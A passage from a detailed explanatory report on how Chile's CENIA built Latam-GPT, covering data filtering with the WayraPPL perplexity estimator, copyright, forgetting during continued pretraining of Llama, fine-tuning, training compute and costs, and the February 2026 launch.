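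The method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher":

1. The teacher, a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters, reads a document and predicts each of its tokens, which gives the document's perplexity.
2. The team collects many such scores for texts in English, Spanish and Portuguese.
3. The student, with 55 million parameters, reads the same texts and estimates each one's perplexity directly. Training adjusts its parameters until the estimates come close to the teacher's scores.
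4. The student then scores the full collection.
5. Developers discard documents whose scores fall outside a chosen range. They can also sort the rest from easy to hard, an approach called curriculum learning.

According to the abstract of *WayraPPL*, the student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the teacher's. The student ran about 10.5 times as fast, used a quarter of the memory, and could score 100 million documents in 0.94 days instead of 10.3.

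A rank correlation of 1 means that both models put the documents in the same order. The standard formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of documents and *d* is the difference between a document's two positions. At 0.94, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the student's and the teacher's positions is a tenth of the list, or about ten positions in a list of 100. This is accurate enough for throwing out the worst fifth of a collection, though the exact order of the rest means little.

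The student's model card, LatamGPT's *Wayra-Perplexity-Estimator-55M*, gives inconsistent speed figures. It lists the version optimised for Nvidia's A100 chip at 50,000 texts a second, but also gives a time of about two hours for 100,000 texts, which would take two seconds at that speed. Someone probably wrote 100,000 instead of 100 million, because the card's times for the two slower models fit 100 million texts: 28 hours at 1,000 a second for the ordinary version of the student and 139 hours at 200 a second for the teacher. Even with 100 million texts, the fast version would need only 33 minutes, so one of its figures must also be wrong. The talk's result corresponds to about 1,200 documents a second, close to the speed of the ordinary version.

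A filter that removes high-perplexity documents would remove some of the most useful texts for Latam-GPT along with the bad scans. A text full of Mapuche place names gets a high perplexity from a Llama model because Llama was trained on few texts like it, which is also why the project wants it. The developers seem aware of this, since the card's suggested citation describes the tool as estimating "data novelty", but a single number cannot separate novelty from noise. The student model also processes at most 512 tokens, about one page. The sample code cuts off anything longer, so a book would be scored on its title page and table of contents unless the team split it up first.

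Outside evidence supports filtering by perplexity more strongly than sorting by it. In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2025), Ankner and colleagues filtered training text with a 125-million-parameter model. This raised the average test score of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 2.04 points and let it match the unfiltered baseline in up to 1.45 times fewer steps. *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that starting with easier text helped preserve Llama 3's English when the model was adapted to Chinese. However, *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) found no statistically significant gain from perplexity order over random order in small-scale experiments. The WayraPPL abstract claims better results than two simpler methods but gives no numbers for the comparison.

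No published document confirms that CENIA used WayraPPL on Corpus 1.0. In his slides, Florez recommends perplexity for curriculum learning during continued pretraining, and the project released the tool under its own name, so CENIA probably used it to some extent. But neither model card mentions it, and *ILIA 2025* had already reported a completed first training run before the December 2025 talk.

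### Permission and copyright

CENIA asked its partners for permission, which most developers of large models don't do. Patricia Díaz, a lawyer and the director of Datysoc, advised on copyright and data reuse. The team also removed or altered personal details so that readers could not identify individuals, which was important for court rulings and human rights files.

But an institution can agree to share texts without owning the rights to them, as when a university library hands over scans of books. Parliamentary transcripts and court rulings are safer, because many countries exclude official texts from copyright. Díaz described the region's law as uncertain, with few copyright exceptions that would help, one of them Cuba's. *Between Algorithms and Rights*, which compares answers from national groups of intellectual property specialists, also found that, apart from Brazil, most of the countries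 it covered had no specific legislation and no workable copyright exception for training AI.

The legal basis for using web text is weaker. Díaz said that one way the project managed legal risk was to use a database it published in November 2024, derived from an existing one under an open licence. She almost certainly meant the RedPajama subset. However, the compilers of a crawl cannot use an open licence to grant rights that belong to the people who wrote the individual pages. The dataset's page acknowledges that Latin American law may differ from that of the United States, where the compilers are based, and gives an address for complaints.

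In *LATAM-GPT*, the site KnowledgeGov describes the project's data as "ethically sourced" and regionally contributed. That description is reasonable for the partners' text, but not for the corpus's web text or the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had used before CENIA began.

### Indigenous languages

The model card lists Spanish, Portuguese and English as the supported languages and warns of limited performance in any other. KnowledgeGov also counts Indigenous languages among those the model reflects, and Brookings names Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun as part of the corpus, but the model card does not support either claim.

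The confusion may come from the card's list of subjects, which includes "Indigenous peoples" and "dialects and languages". A Spanish article about the Mapuche would count under both even if it contained no Mapudungun. CENIA's own plans were more cautious than the press reports. *ILIA 2025* described Indigenous-language content as an aim, and Marca Chile wrote at the launch that these languages would be added gradually.

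The corpus may still contain some text in Indigenous languages, from bilingual documents or web pages that the language filters missed. If the team did use WayraPPL, a cut-off for high perplexity would have removed most of this text, because the tool was trained only on Spanish, Portuguese and English. The gap in Indigenous-language text matters most for Paraguay, which is on the card's list of countries and where most people speak Guaraní.

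## 2025: the training method and the problem of forgetting

CENIA's pre-training team wanted the model to learn as much as possible from the regional corpus while forgetting as little as possible from Meta's training. Florez calls this trade-off "Forget vs. Adaptation" in his slides. The team could control the order of the text, the learning rate, and how much text similar to Meta's original training data to mix in.

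### Why new text damages old abilities

Continued pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error on the new text. Errors on algebra or Python code count only if the new text includes such material. Training will therefore change a parameter to make a transcript from the Peruvian Congress slightly more predictable, even if the old value helped with algebra.

An invented model with a single parameter, *w*, is enough to show the effect. Suppose its error on an old task is (w − 1)² and its error on a new task is (w − 3)². Earlier training has left *w* at 1, the best value for the old task. Each step of new training moves *w* downhill on the new error, by the learning rate times the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens:

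| Training on the new task only | *w* | New error | Old error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 1.4 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| After 2 steps | 1.72 | 1.64 | 0.52 |
| After 5 steps | 2.34 | 0.43 | 1.81 |
| After many steps | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The first step reduces the new error by 1.44 and raises the old one by only 0.16. Later steps raise the old error more for each unit they take off the new one, because the old error grows with the square of the distance from the starting point. A lower learning rate, for the same number of steps, keeps *w* closer to 1.

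If a fifth of the training examples are replayed from the old task, the program minimises 0.2(w − 1)² + 0.8(w − 3)², and *w* settles at 2.6 instead of 3. This lowers the error on the old task from 4 to 2.56 and raises the error on the new one from 0 to 0.16.

In a model with 70 billion parameters, far more combinations of values suit both old and new text. A court ruling in Spanish also draws on much of the same grammar and general knowledge as the text Meta used. Forgetting is therefore rarely total. But training on 300 billion tokens takes many steps, and Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* that the risk grows with the number of training steps on new text.

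### The fall from 73% to 63%

CENIA's team saw forgetting in its own tests. One of Florez's slides reports that the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 73% to 63%. Guessing among the four options for each question would score about 25%, so the model lost roughly a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The team also tracked the model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

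Florez credits the result to the LatamGPT team without identifying the run. It is probably not a simple before-and-after comparison for LatamGPT 1.0, because the starting score on the slide is 73%, while vgaraujov gives 79.3% as the MMLU score of Meta's base model. The team may have used different prompts, a translated version of the test or fewer worked examples, any of which can change a score by several points. Or it may have taken the first measurement after training had begun.

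In the talk, the result is an example of what can go wrong, and it comes before the slides on learning rates and replay. I guess from that order that it came from an early run that led the team to change its settings.

Either way, 63% can't be taken as the published model's MMLU score, although that model trails Meta's instruct version on general tests.

### Two phases and a falling learning rate

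Florez's slides describe a plan to train the model in two phases, first on 240 billion tokens of a "general blend", then on 60 billion tokens of high-quality text and questions with answers. The total of 300 billion is close to the 297 billion tokens of the finished corpus, so the team probably followed a similar plan.

The learning rate follows a cosine schedule, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end:

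η(t) = η_end + ½ (η_start − η_end)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here η is the learning rate, *t* the number of tokens processed so far and *T* the total. Suppose the rate starts at 10⁻⁵, one of the values the team tried, and ends at zero, as on the slide. When the second phase begins, *t*/*T* is 240/300, or 0.8, and the cosine of 0.8π is −0.809. The rate is then

η = ½ × 10⁻⁵ × (1 − 0.809) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

or just under a tenth of its starting value. Adding up the learning rate over the whole run, the last 60 billion tokens account for only 1.3% of the total. That understates their influence, because no later text overwrites what the model learns from them, but it does mean that the second phase can only make small adjustments.

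The team may also have sorted documents by difficulty within each phase, perhaps with *WayraPPL*. *Efficient Pretraining of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an announcement by the Peruvian university UCSP of a talk by Florez, mentions "curriculum design" as part of the work on Latam-GPT.

### Nvidia's recipe and the "9%-16%" gain

Most of this plan comes from Nvidia's *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method for continued pretraining developed on a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Florez's motto nearly matches the paper's title, and his slides repeat its terms "general blend" and "QA blend", its cosine schedule and its advice to favour non-web sources and high-quality web pages.

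They changed one thing at a time and measured the average score on four tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, a programming test and the MGSM maths problems in Spanish, Japanese and Thai. All rows below except the first and last show results after 300 billion tokens of further training, the same amount as in CENIA's plan.

| Nvidia's training run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 48.9 |
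| More of the original text mix | 51.5 |
| Question-and-answer text added throughout | 53.4 |
| Question-and-answer text added only for the last 50 billion tokens | 54.3 |
| Improved mixes in both phases | 55.4 |
| Learning rate falling to a hundredth of its starting value instead of zero | 55.7 |
| Change of mix when the rate reaches a fifth of its starting value | 56.1 |
| The same recipe over 1 trillion tokens | 56.8 |

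The model did better when Parmar and colleagues held the questions and answers back until late in the run. They suspected that unfamiliar text could make training unstable while the learning rate was still high. Even in the second phase, questions and answers made up only about a tenth of the text. If CENIA used a similar share, perhaps 6 billion of its 60 billion tokens were questions and answers.

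The table also explains a claim in Florez's slides, which list "9%-16% Avg. Accuracy" on tests like MMLU and HellaSwag among the features of continued pretraining. Both numbers match Nvidia's results:

- **9%** is the gain from 51.5 to 56.1, which compares the finished recipe with more training on the original mix.
- **16%** is the gain from 48.9 to 56.8, which compares the base model with the run of 1 trillion tokens, more than three times CENIA's budget.

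These are relative gains, equal to 4.6 and 7.9 points, and were not measured on Latam-GPT. Nvidia's model improved on MMLU from 59.3% to 63.8% over 300 billion tokens, but the only MMLU change Florez reports for his own team's work is a decline.

CENIA's split between the phases differs slightly from Nvidia's best one. On Nvidia's schedule, the learning rate falls to a fifth of its starting value after about 213 billion of 300 billion tokens, which leaves 87 billion for the second phase. It falls to a tenth after about 241 billion, almost exactly where CENIA planned its change. Nvidia's run with a change at that point scored 55.0, but its run with a change at 250 billion scored 55.7. Because the results are so uneven, a one-point difference is weak evidence that CENIA chose badly.

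The difference in training text is a bigger reason to doubt that Nvidia's gains would carry over. Parmar and colleagues had their model's original training data and reused it for nearly all of the further training, so their recipe amounted to replay on a huge scale. They wanted to improve general abilities and left it to others to study how to add new knowledge efficiently. CENIA mainly wanted to add new knowledge, and it did not have Meta's training data. Parmar and colleagues warned that their results would probably not extend to very different settings.

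Nvidia's team found that starting without the optimizer state, the running averages of past adjustments that training software stores, made almost no difference to the scores. This finding does help any team that starts from a downloaded model, because developers seldom publish the optimizer state with the weights.

### Choosing the learning rate

Florez's slides compare runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, again using MMLU and HellaSwag. The runs at the two lower rates are labeled "STEM Memory Replay", meaning that the team mixed in science and mathematics text to protect the model's abilities in those subjects. The run at the highest rate seems to have no such label. If it had no replay, a better result at the lower rates could come from either the replay or the learning rate.

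Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model at a peak learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so a run at 10⁻⁴ restarts training of the finished model at two-thirds of that peak. For its largest model, Meta lowered the rate to a hundredth of the peak by the end of training. If it did the same for the 70-billion-parameter model, the final rate was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the lowest of CENIA's three rates.

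Parmar and colleagues recommend starting at the learning rate where pretraining ended, without a warmup (a gradual increase at the beginning). Every warmup they tried lowered the scores. But their model had finished pretraining at a tenth of its peak rate. For Llama, the same rule could give a rate so low that the model hardly learns the new text, so a team might reasonably start higher and accept some forgetting. A rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ looks sensible on these numbers.

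Florez's slides are inconsistent about which learning rate CENIA chose. One describes a "high initial LR" for continued pretraining. The schedule slide lists 1e-7 as a "moderate" value and 3e-7 as a "higher" one, apparently for the start of the first phase, but both are below all three rates in the comparison. It also defines a third rate, LR3, as "125% LR3", which is circular. If this means 125% of the previous rate, the team considered raising the rate by a quarter at some point, perhaps when the text changed. The rate used for LatamGPT 1.0 could be any of these.

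### Replay without the original data

Science and mathematics were a natural choice for replay because about a quarter of Meta's training text was maths and reasoning, and parliamentary transcripts and library records contain little of either. MMLU also has many science questions, so any loss in science would show up quickly in the team's tests.

CENIA could only imitate Meta's original training text, because Meta has published the rough proportions of its mix but not the documents. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer* (2024) describes this as a general problem in adapting leading models, since approximate replay is less effective and developers must also limit how the weights change. It proposes Branch-and-Merge, which trains separate copies of a model on different parts of the new data and then merges their weights. Developers can also make up for the missing data by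 having the base model write its own training text, which *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) calls self-generated replay.

The strongest evidence for replay at a comparable scale comes from Abbes and colleagues, who trained models of the Llama design on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Replay made learning more stable and prevented forgetting, at several model sizes. So did gradient alignment, which builds on a simple piece of calculus. For a small training step on new text,

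change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are lists of slopes, showing how the error on old and new text depends on each parameter. If the two lists mostly agree, the product is positive and the step reduces both errors. If they mostly disagree, the model forgets. Gradient alignment steers training towards steps on which they agree, and Abbes and colleagues combined it with replay in a method efficient enough for large language models.

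More recent work tries to use the replay budget better. Most developers draw old examples at random, although a model may forget some facts much faster than others. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) borrows spaced repetition from flashcards. For each old example, the program records the number of past reviews, how easily the model retains the example and the training step at which its next review is due. The paper appeared in August 2026, too late for LatamGPT 1.0, but CENIA could try the method on the next version.

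The amount of replay used to train the published model is unclear. Corpus 1.0 has 297 billion tokens and the plan allowed for 300 billion, which leaves almost no room for additional replay data. Either the corpus includes general science and English text that served as replay, or the final run had little replay. The first seems more likely, because the model card lists the hard sciences among the corpus's subjects and English among the supported languages.

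### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the model's errors on tokens in the example answer, not those in the request. The examples also mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so the model learns when to stop. For this reason, the developers warn users on Hugging Face not to change the conversation format supplied with the model.

The model card describes the fine-tuning data in one sentence, as examples meant to improve instruction following, conversation and usefulness in language tasks. It does not state how many examples there were, what languages they were in, who wrote them, the learning rate or the length of training. The promised technical report, which is meant to cover the training stages, had not appeared when vgaraujov tested the model in June 2026.

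These gaps matter because fine-tuning can also cause forgetting. Training on many examples of conversation and few of mathematics could make the model worse at mathematics. If another language model generated the answers, as is common, Latam-GPT may have picked up that model's errors as well as its style. CENIA has not released the weights from before fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot measure the effect of each stage.

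Because CENIA started from the base model, it also had to repeat work that Meta had already done for its instruct version. Meta's paper describes six rounds of fine-tuning and preference training for that version.

### The planned preference stage

Florez's slides list a third stage for Latam-GPT, alignment by direct preference optimization (DPO). Fine-tuning shows a model one good answer to each request, while DPO uses two answers, one marked as better. For the question about the Mapuche language, the preferred answer might be a clear sentence naming Mapudungun, and the rejected one a rambling paragraph that names it at the end.

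The method needs two copies of the fine-tuned model. One stays frozen, and the other goes through training. Let *a* be the probability that the trained copy gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Let *b* be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The error for the pair is

−ln σ(β(ln a − ln b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start the copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the error is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer four times as probable and the rejected answer half as probable, ln *a* − ln *b* is ln 8, or about 2.08, and with β set to 0.1 the error falls to 0.59.

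As the gap between the ratios widens, the error levels off, so further changes to the model reduce it less. A larger β makes this happen sooner, which keeps the trained copy closer to the frozen one. Next-token training on new text has no such constraint. Even in preference training the constraint is loose, because it depends on the answers in the preference data and does little to protect abilities those answers don't involve.

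LatamGPT 1.0 has "SFT" in its file name, and the model card describes only continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In late July 2026 the project's page on Hugging Face listed only two models, LatamGPT 1.0 and the small perplexity estimator, so CENIA had not published a DPO version by then.

Other developers treat a model that has had SFT but no preference training as unfinished. *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, from the US research institute Ai2, lists separate SFT and DPO versions of the institute's Llama-based Tülu 3 models. Poro 2 70B is an even closer parallel, because its developers adapted Llama 3.1 70B to Finnish in much the same way. The *Poro 2 70B SFT Model Card* describes the SFT version as an intermediate step, intended mainly for researchers, and directs most users to the DPO version. The lack of preference training probably affects the style and helpfulness of LatamGPT's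 answers more than its regional knowledge, since preference pairs teach a model few new facts.

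## The computers: Amazon's cloud, the Tarapacá centre and the cost of training

CENIA trained LatamGPT 1.0 on Amazon Web Services (AWS). AFP reported at the launch that the team had developed the first version there and would train later ones on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile. Access Partnership also listed the model as "trained in the AWS cloud" and named AWS among the organisations presenting it.

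The team trained initial versions of the model in Chile on CENIA's own machines, spreading the work over several servers with multiple chips each, according to the centre's annual report, *Memoria Año 2024* (2025). This may be why *ILIA 2025* placed the training both in Chile and on Amazon servers in the United States. Amazon's machines were almost certainly abroad, because in May 2025 Amazon was still planning its first full group of Chilean data centres, for the end of 2026.

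AWS covered at least part of the bill with credits, which customers can spend only on Amazon's services. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* values the credits at $2 million but gives no source for the figure. Interesante had interviewed Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, so the figure may have come from the project itself.

The planned chip counts also suggest that the model was trained in the cloud. Florez's slides list 128 or 256 H200s, more than the 96 planned for the Tarapacá machine.

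### The Tarapacá centre

Press reports often describe the university's computing centre in Arica as if it had trained the model. In September 2025 WIRED called it "a fundamental pillar" of Latam-GPT and described its 12 nodes (servers with eight H200s each) in the present tense. Rivero wrote in March 2026 that universities across the region "now have access" to computing resources that had not existed three years earlier.

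That was premature for Arica. In February 2026 bne IntelliNews reported that the supercomputer was still being installed and should be running in the first half of the year. On 6 December, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026), a Chilean radio programme, interviewed the Tarapacá researcher David Laroze about "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica. The wording suggests the centre was still not running ten months after Latam-GPT's launch.

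CENIA's annual report and WIRED both put the cost of the centre at $10 million, while bne IntelliNews puts the cost of the supercomputer at $4.5 million. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes the building, power supply and cooling.

In the grant application *Foundational Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (FAIRR)*, Devia Manriquez (2025) asked Chile's research agency to fund three servers for CENIA, each with eight H200s. The quoted price for the three was 815 million pesos before tax, or about $870,000 at roughly 940 pesos to the dollar. Twelve such servers would cost about $3.5 million, or $4.1 million with Chile's 19% sales tax. A fast network and storage would add to that, so $4.5 million looks like a reasonable price for the Arica machine.

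The three servers were meant for a university campus in Santiago. CENIA and the University of Tarapacá also belong to the consortium behind SCAI-LAB, another centre in the capital, at the University of Chile. Inria Chile says the state is providing "$7 billion" for SCAI-LAB, which must mean Chilean pesos, or between US$7 million and US$8 million. Both plans are separate from the Arica centre.

### Six days or a month

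Florez's slides estimate that continued pretraining would take six days on 128 H200s. Using the total of 1.26 × 10²³ operations worked out earlier, and 518,400 seconds in six days, each chip would have to perform

1.26 × 10²³ ÷ (128 × 518,400) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

Nvidia advertises almost exactly this speed, 1.98 × 10¹⁵, as the H200's peak for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if developers have set half of the weights to zero in a regular pattern, which does not apply to ordinary training of a dense model like Llama. Without sparsity, the peak is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵.

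The estimate probably came from mistakenly dividing by the chips' sparse peak instead of their ordinary peak. Using the sparse peak gives 5.8 days for continued pretraining and 38.4 days for Florez's from-scratch run, which round up to the 6 and 39 days on his slides. Doubling the number of chips to 256 would not make six days realistic, since each chip would still need to run at 96% of its ordinary peak.

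Real training runs fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 38% to 43% of peak for its largest model. At 40%, CENIA's run would take about 29 days on 128 chips, or a little over 14 days on 256.

A Japanese project that did nearly the same job on AWS provides a better test. ZenML's *Training a 70B Japanese Large Language Model with Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) describes how the Institute of Science Tokyo trained Llama 3.3 70B further on 314 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text. It took 16 days on 256 H100s, which have less memory than H200s but the same peak speed. The chips averaged about 38% of their ordinary peak. At that rate, training on 297 billion tokens with 128 chips would take 30 days.

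Florez's slides also contain a more realistic estimate. One column gives 14 months on 256 H200s to train a model with 671 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures match DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. That run needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule, so each chip would average about 35% of its ordinary peak. At that speed, CENIA's run would take 33 days on 128 chips.

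The main training run probably took about a month if CENIA used 128 chips, or two weeks if it used 256. These estimates exclude restarts after hardware failures, test runs at different learning rates, and supervised fine-tuning.

The table uses the same arithmetic to estimate what the Arica centre could do, assuming that all 96 chips run without interruption at 40% of their ordinary peak.

| Training run | Time on 96 H200s |
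|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens | 38 days |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 256 days |
| The early-2025 plan, with 55 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens | 302 days |
| Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B | More than 5 years |

The third row may help explain why CENIA changed its plan. Even if the university had switched the machine on in February 2025, training would have lasted until December, well after the promised June launch. The centre would be big enough for another round of continued pretraining, though.

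### Spreading one model over many chips

Speed is one reason to use 128 chips. Memory is another, because a 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on a single chip during training.

Each weight is usually a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes, so the weights alone need 140 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store a gradient (the slope of the error) for each parameter, along with the optimizer's two running averages of past gradients. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per parameter:

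| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| The optimizer's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| **All of the above** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |

The precise copy of the weights is needed because the updates are so small. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical step might change a weight of 0.02 by 0.05 per cent. The 16-bit format used for training large models has only two or three significant digits, so rounding would erase the change.

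A node with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so even a whole node has almost no memory left over. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients. Storing just the input to each of the 80 layers for a text of 8,192 tokens takes about 11 gigabytes. Florez's slide gives the memory needed for training as "140TB", more than a hundred times too much. This may be a mistake for the 140 gigabytes of weights.

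The slides show two ways of dividing the model, one inside each node and the other between nodes.

Inside a node, CENIA planned to use tensor parallelism, which splits the individual matrices among the eight chips. Llama's dimensions suit this well. Each chip can take one of the eight key-value heads, together with the eight query heads that share it. In the feed-forward step, each chip can handle 3,584 of the 28,672 channels. All eight chips work on the same token at once, and each produces a partial version of the 8,192-number output. They must add these partial results together before any of them can continue.

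Each of the 80 layers requires two of these additions when the model makes its predictions and two more when the program works out the gradients, or 320 in all. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each addition involves 134 megabytes of numbers, and the standard method passes 1.75 times that amount through every chip. Together, the 320 additions pass about 75 gigabytes through each chip.

According to Florez's figures, chips in the same node exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's NVLink connections, while chips in different nodes exchange it at 50 to 100 gigabytes per second over InfiniBand, a supercomputer network. Moving 75 gigabytes takes less than a tenth of a second inside a node and between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds across nodes. Eight chips running at 40% of peak speed take about 1.1 seconds to do the calculations for the same text. Splitting matrices across nodes could therefore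 double the training time.

Between nodes, the plan was to use fully sharded data parallelism. Each node works on different texts, so the nodes do not need each other's results for every layer. They do have to combine their gradients, so that all of them continue with the same weights. The simplest way would be for every node to hold a complete copy of everything in the table above, but that would fill its memory. Instead, each node permanently stores only a share:

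1. Before a layer's calculation, each chip collects the missing pieces of its part of that layer from the corresponding chips in the other nodes.
2. It does the calculation and discards the borrowed pieces.
3. When the program works out the gradients, the chips collect the pieces again.
4. They add up the gradients from all the nodes, and each chip receives the totals for the share it stores.
5. Each chip updates its own share of the weights.

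With 128 chips (16 nodes), each chip stores 1/128 of the 1,120 gigabytes, or less than 9 gigabytes. The rest of its memory is free for activations and for weights copied temporarily from other chips.

This also involves a lot of traffic, about 49 gigabytes per chip per round, which takes half a second to a second over InfiniBand. But a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while computing the current one, so most of the transfer need not cause delay. The traffic also stays the same if each node processes more text per round, whereas the traffic from tensor parallelism grows with every token.

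Another option, pipeline parallelism, gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Florez's slides note that later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. The Japanese team combined four kinds of parallelism. For a model of this size, the choice may not matter much, provided that the heaviest traffic stays inside the nodes. AWS (2025) compared three ways of splitting Llama 3.1 70B over 128 H100s and plotted their relative speeds on a scale running only from 0.96 to 1.02. One of the three used eight-way tensor parallelism and no pipeline, as in CENIA's plan.

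### What the training cost

AFP reported that CENIA had developed Latam-GPT for "a mere $550,000". Coverage of the project also mentions several larger and smaller sums, which pay for different things.

| Amount | Source of the money or figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $550,000 | About $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF | Initial funding for the project |
| $2 million | AWS credits, according to Interesante | Cloud computing |
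| $360,000 | Florez's estimate | One run of continued pretraining |
| $4.5 million or $10 million | Arica supercomputer, or the whole centre | Training later versions |

Microsoft's $250,000 in credits, announced in October 2026, came after the release and is separate from CAF's contribution of the same size.

The $360,000 estimate does not fit the training time given in the slides. Six days on 128 chips is 18,432 chip-hours, which works out to almost $20 per chip-hour. With 256 chips, the rate would be $9.77, close to the $10.02 implied by the slides' other estimate of $1.2 million for 39 days of training from scratch on 128 chips. Both estimates may therefore be based on a rate of about $10 per chip-hour, with 256 chips assumed for continued pretraining.

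A run of 29 days on 128 chips takes 89,088 chip-hours, which lowers the implied price to $4.04 per chip-hour. That is a believable rate for renting an H200, and the slides' estimate for the 671-billion-parameter model implies about $5. The underestimated training time and the high hourly price seem to have roughly offset each other, so $360,000 is a fair guess for the main run. At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost about $445,000.

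CENIA could hardly have paid that from $550,000 and still funded two years of work on data, software and testing. The credits probably covered most of the computing. At $4 to $5 per chip-hour, $2 million would buy four to six runs of this size, enough for the main run and a good deal of experimentation. The credits may also be worth more to CENIA than they cost Amazon, since cloud companies set their own prices.

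The full cost of LatamGPT 1.0 was well above $550,000, even without counting staff whose own institutions paid them. Repeating Meta's pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B on H200s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $22 million at $5 per chip-hour.

Alejandro Barros, an industrial engineering professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that the tiny budget gave Latam-GPT "no chance" against the major models. His prediction is hard to dispute as far as general ability goes, though Soto had already said that CENIA was not trying to compete with those models.

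### The argument about dependence

At the launch, President Boric presented Latam-GPT as a way for the region to become a "sovereign player in the economy of the future". However, Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Universidad Andrés Bello, argued in La Tercera's *Latam-GPT: la encrucijada de la soberanía digital* that the model still depends on outside infrastructure, even if it speaks the region's language. Interesante called the Amazon credits "a stopgap, not a strategy" and urged governments to jointly fund regional computing centres.

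Soto had answered a similar question from WIRED a few months before the launch. "If you want to play football, you need a field and a ball," he said, comparing computing power to the field. He said the region had to develop that computing power "whether in the cloud or in our own data centers", and he considered access more important than ownership. He also compared Latin American researchers without a large model to people trying to study MRI without a scanner.

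Soto's answer is fairly convincing for LatamGPT 1.0. Amazon could have withdrawn its support during training, but it cannot take back the finished weights or the team's experience. The answer is weaker for future versions, because CENIA would need new credits for each one from Amazon, which has its own commercial interests in Chile and plans to invest more than $4 billion there. Amazon would still control the machines even if they were in one of its data centres near Santiago.

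The Arica centre would let Chileans decide when and what to train, and it could save money. Devia Manriquez's application planned for 7,776 hours of use a year over a four-year project. Spread over those hours, the purchase price comes to about $1.16 per chip-hour, compared with $4 or $5 in the cloud. Electricity, staff and the building would add to the cost, and the saving depends on keeping the chips busy.

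The Tarapacá centre would replace the cloud provider, but CENIA would still depend on Nvidia for chips and on other developers for base models. Nvidia is a US company whose exports the US government can restrict. The cloud provider is probably the easiest of the three to replace, because many companies rent out the same chips.

Brookings focuses on whether governments will keep investing over the long term. Rivero cites a discouraging precedent. In 2009 the South American bloc UNASUR announced a fibre-optic network to reduce the continent's reliance on internet routes through the United States, but never built it. The Arica project has got further than that, but delays reduce the value of computing equipment. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, so if the centre opens in 2027, the design of its H200 chips will be more than three years old.

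## February to June 2026: the launch, the weights and the licence

Nobody outside the project could download Latam-GPT when President Boric launched it on 10 February 2026, but much of the press described the event as a release. AFP reported that Chile had launched "an open-source artificial intelligence model", and AP also called Latam-GPT an open source project. Álvaro Soto, then CENIA's director, told AFP that the model would be free of charge for companies and public institutions, but he gave no date. The only business customer in AFP's report, the Chilean company Digevo, planned to use the model for airline and retail customer service.

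According to TVR, the ceremony opened with a reading of "El grito" by the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral. Two days later, Access Partnership listed the project's next steps, which included a model card, safety tests, bias analyses and a decision on whether users would run the model themselves or use a hosted service. By then the project had published *red_pajama_es_hq*, a dataset of filtered Spanish web text, and probably WayraPPL, a small tool for scoring documents, neither of which can answer questions about Latin America.

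The confusion continued into April, when Convergencia Latina wrote that CENIA had released Latam-GPT in February "as a base of code, data and files" for developers to adapt. This description matches the project's intentions more closely than what developers could download at the time.

Researchers close to the project also had to wait. In March, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on Latin American culture for *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. Their table has scores for PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, but only dashes for LatamGPT, with a note that results would follow "using the official release". Co-author Sebastian Cifuentes works at CENIA and is a member of the project's Hugging Face page. The researchers thank the LatamGPT team for sharing results, so they may have seen early scores, but they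 published none.

### The weights arrive

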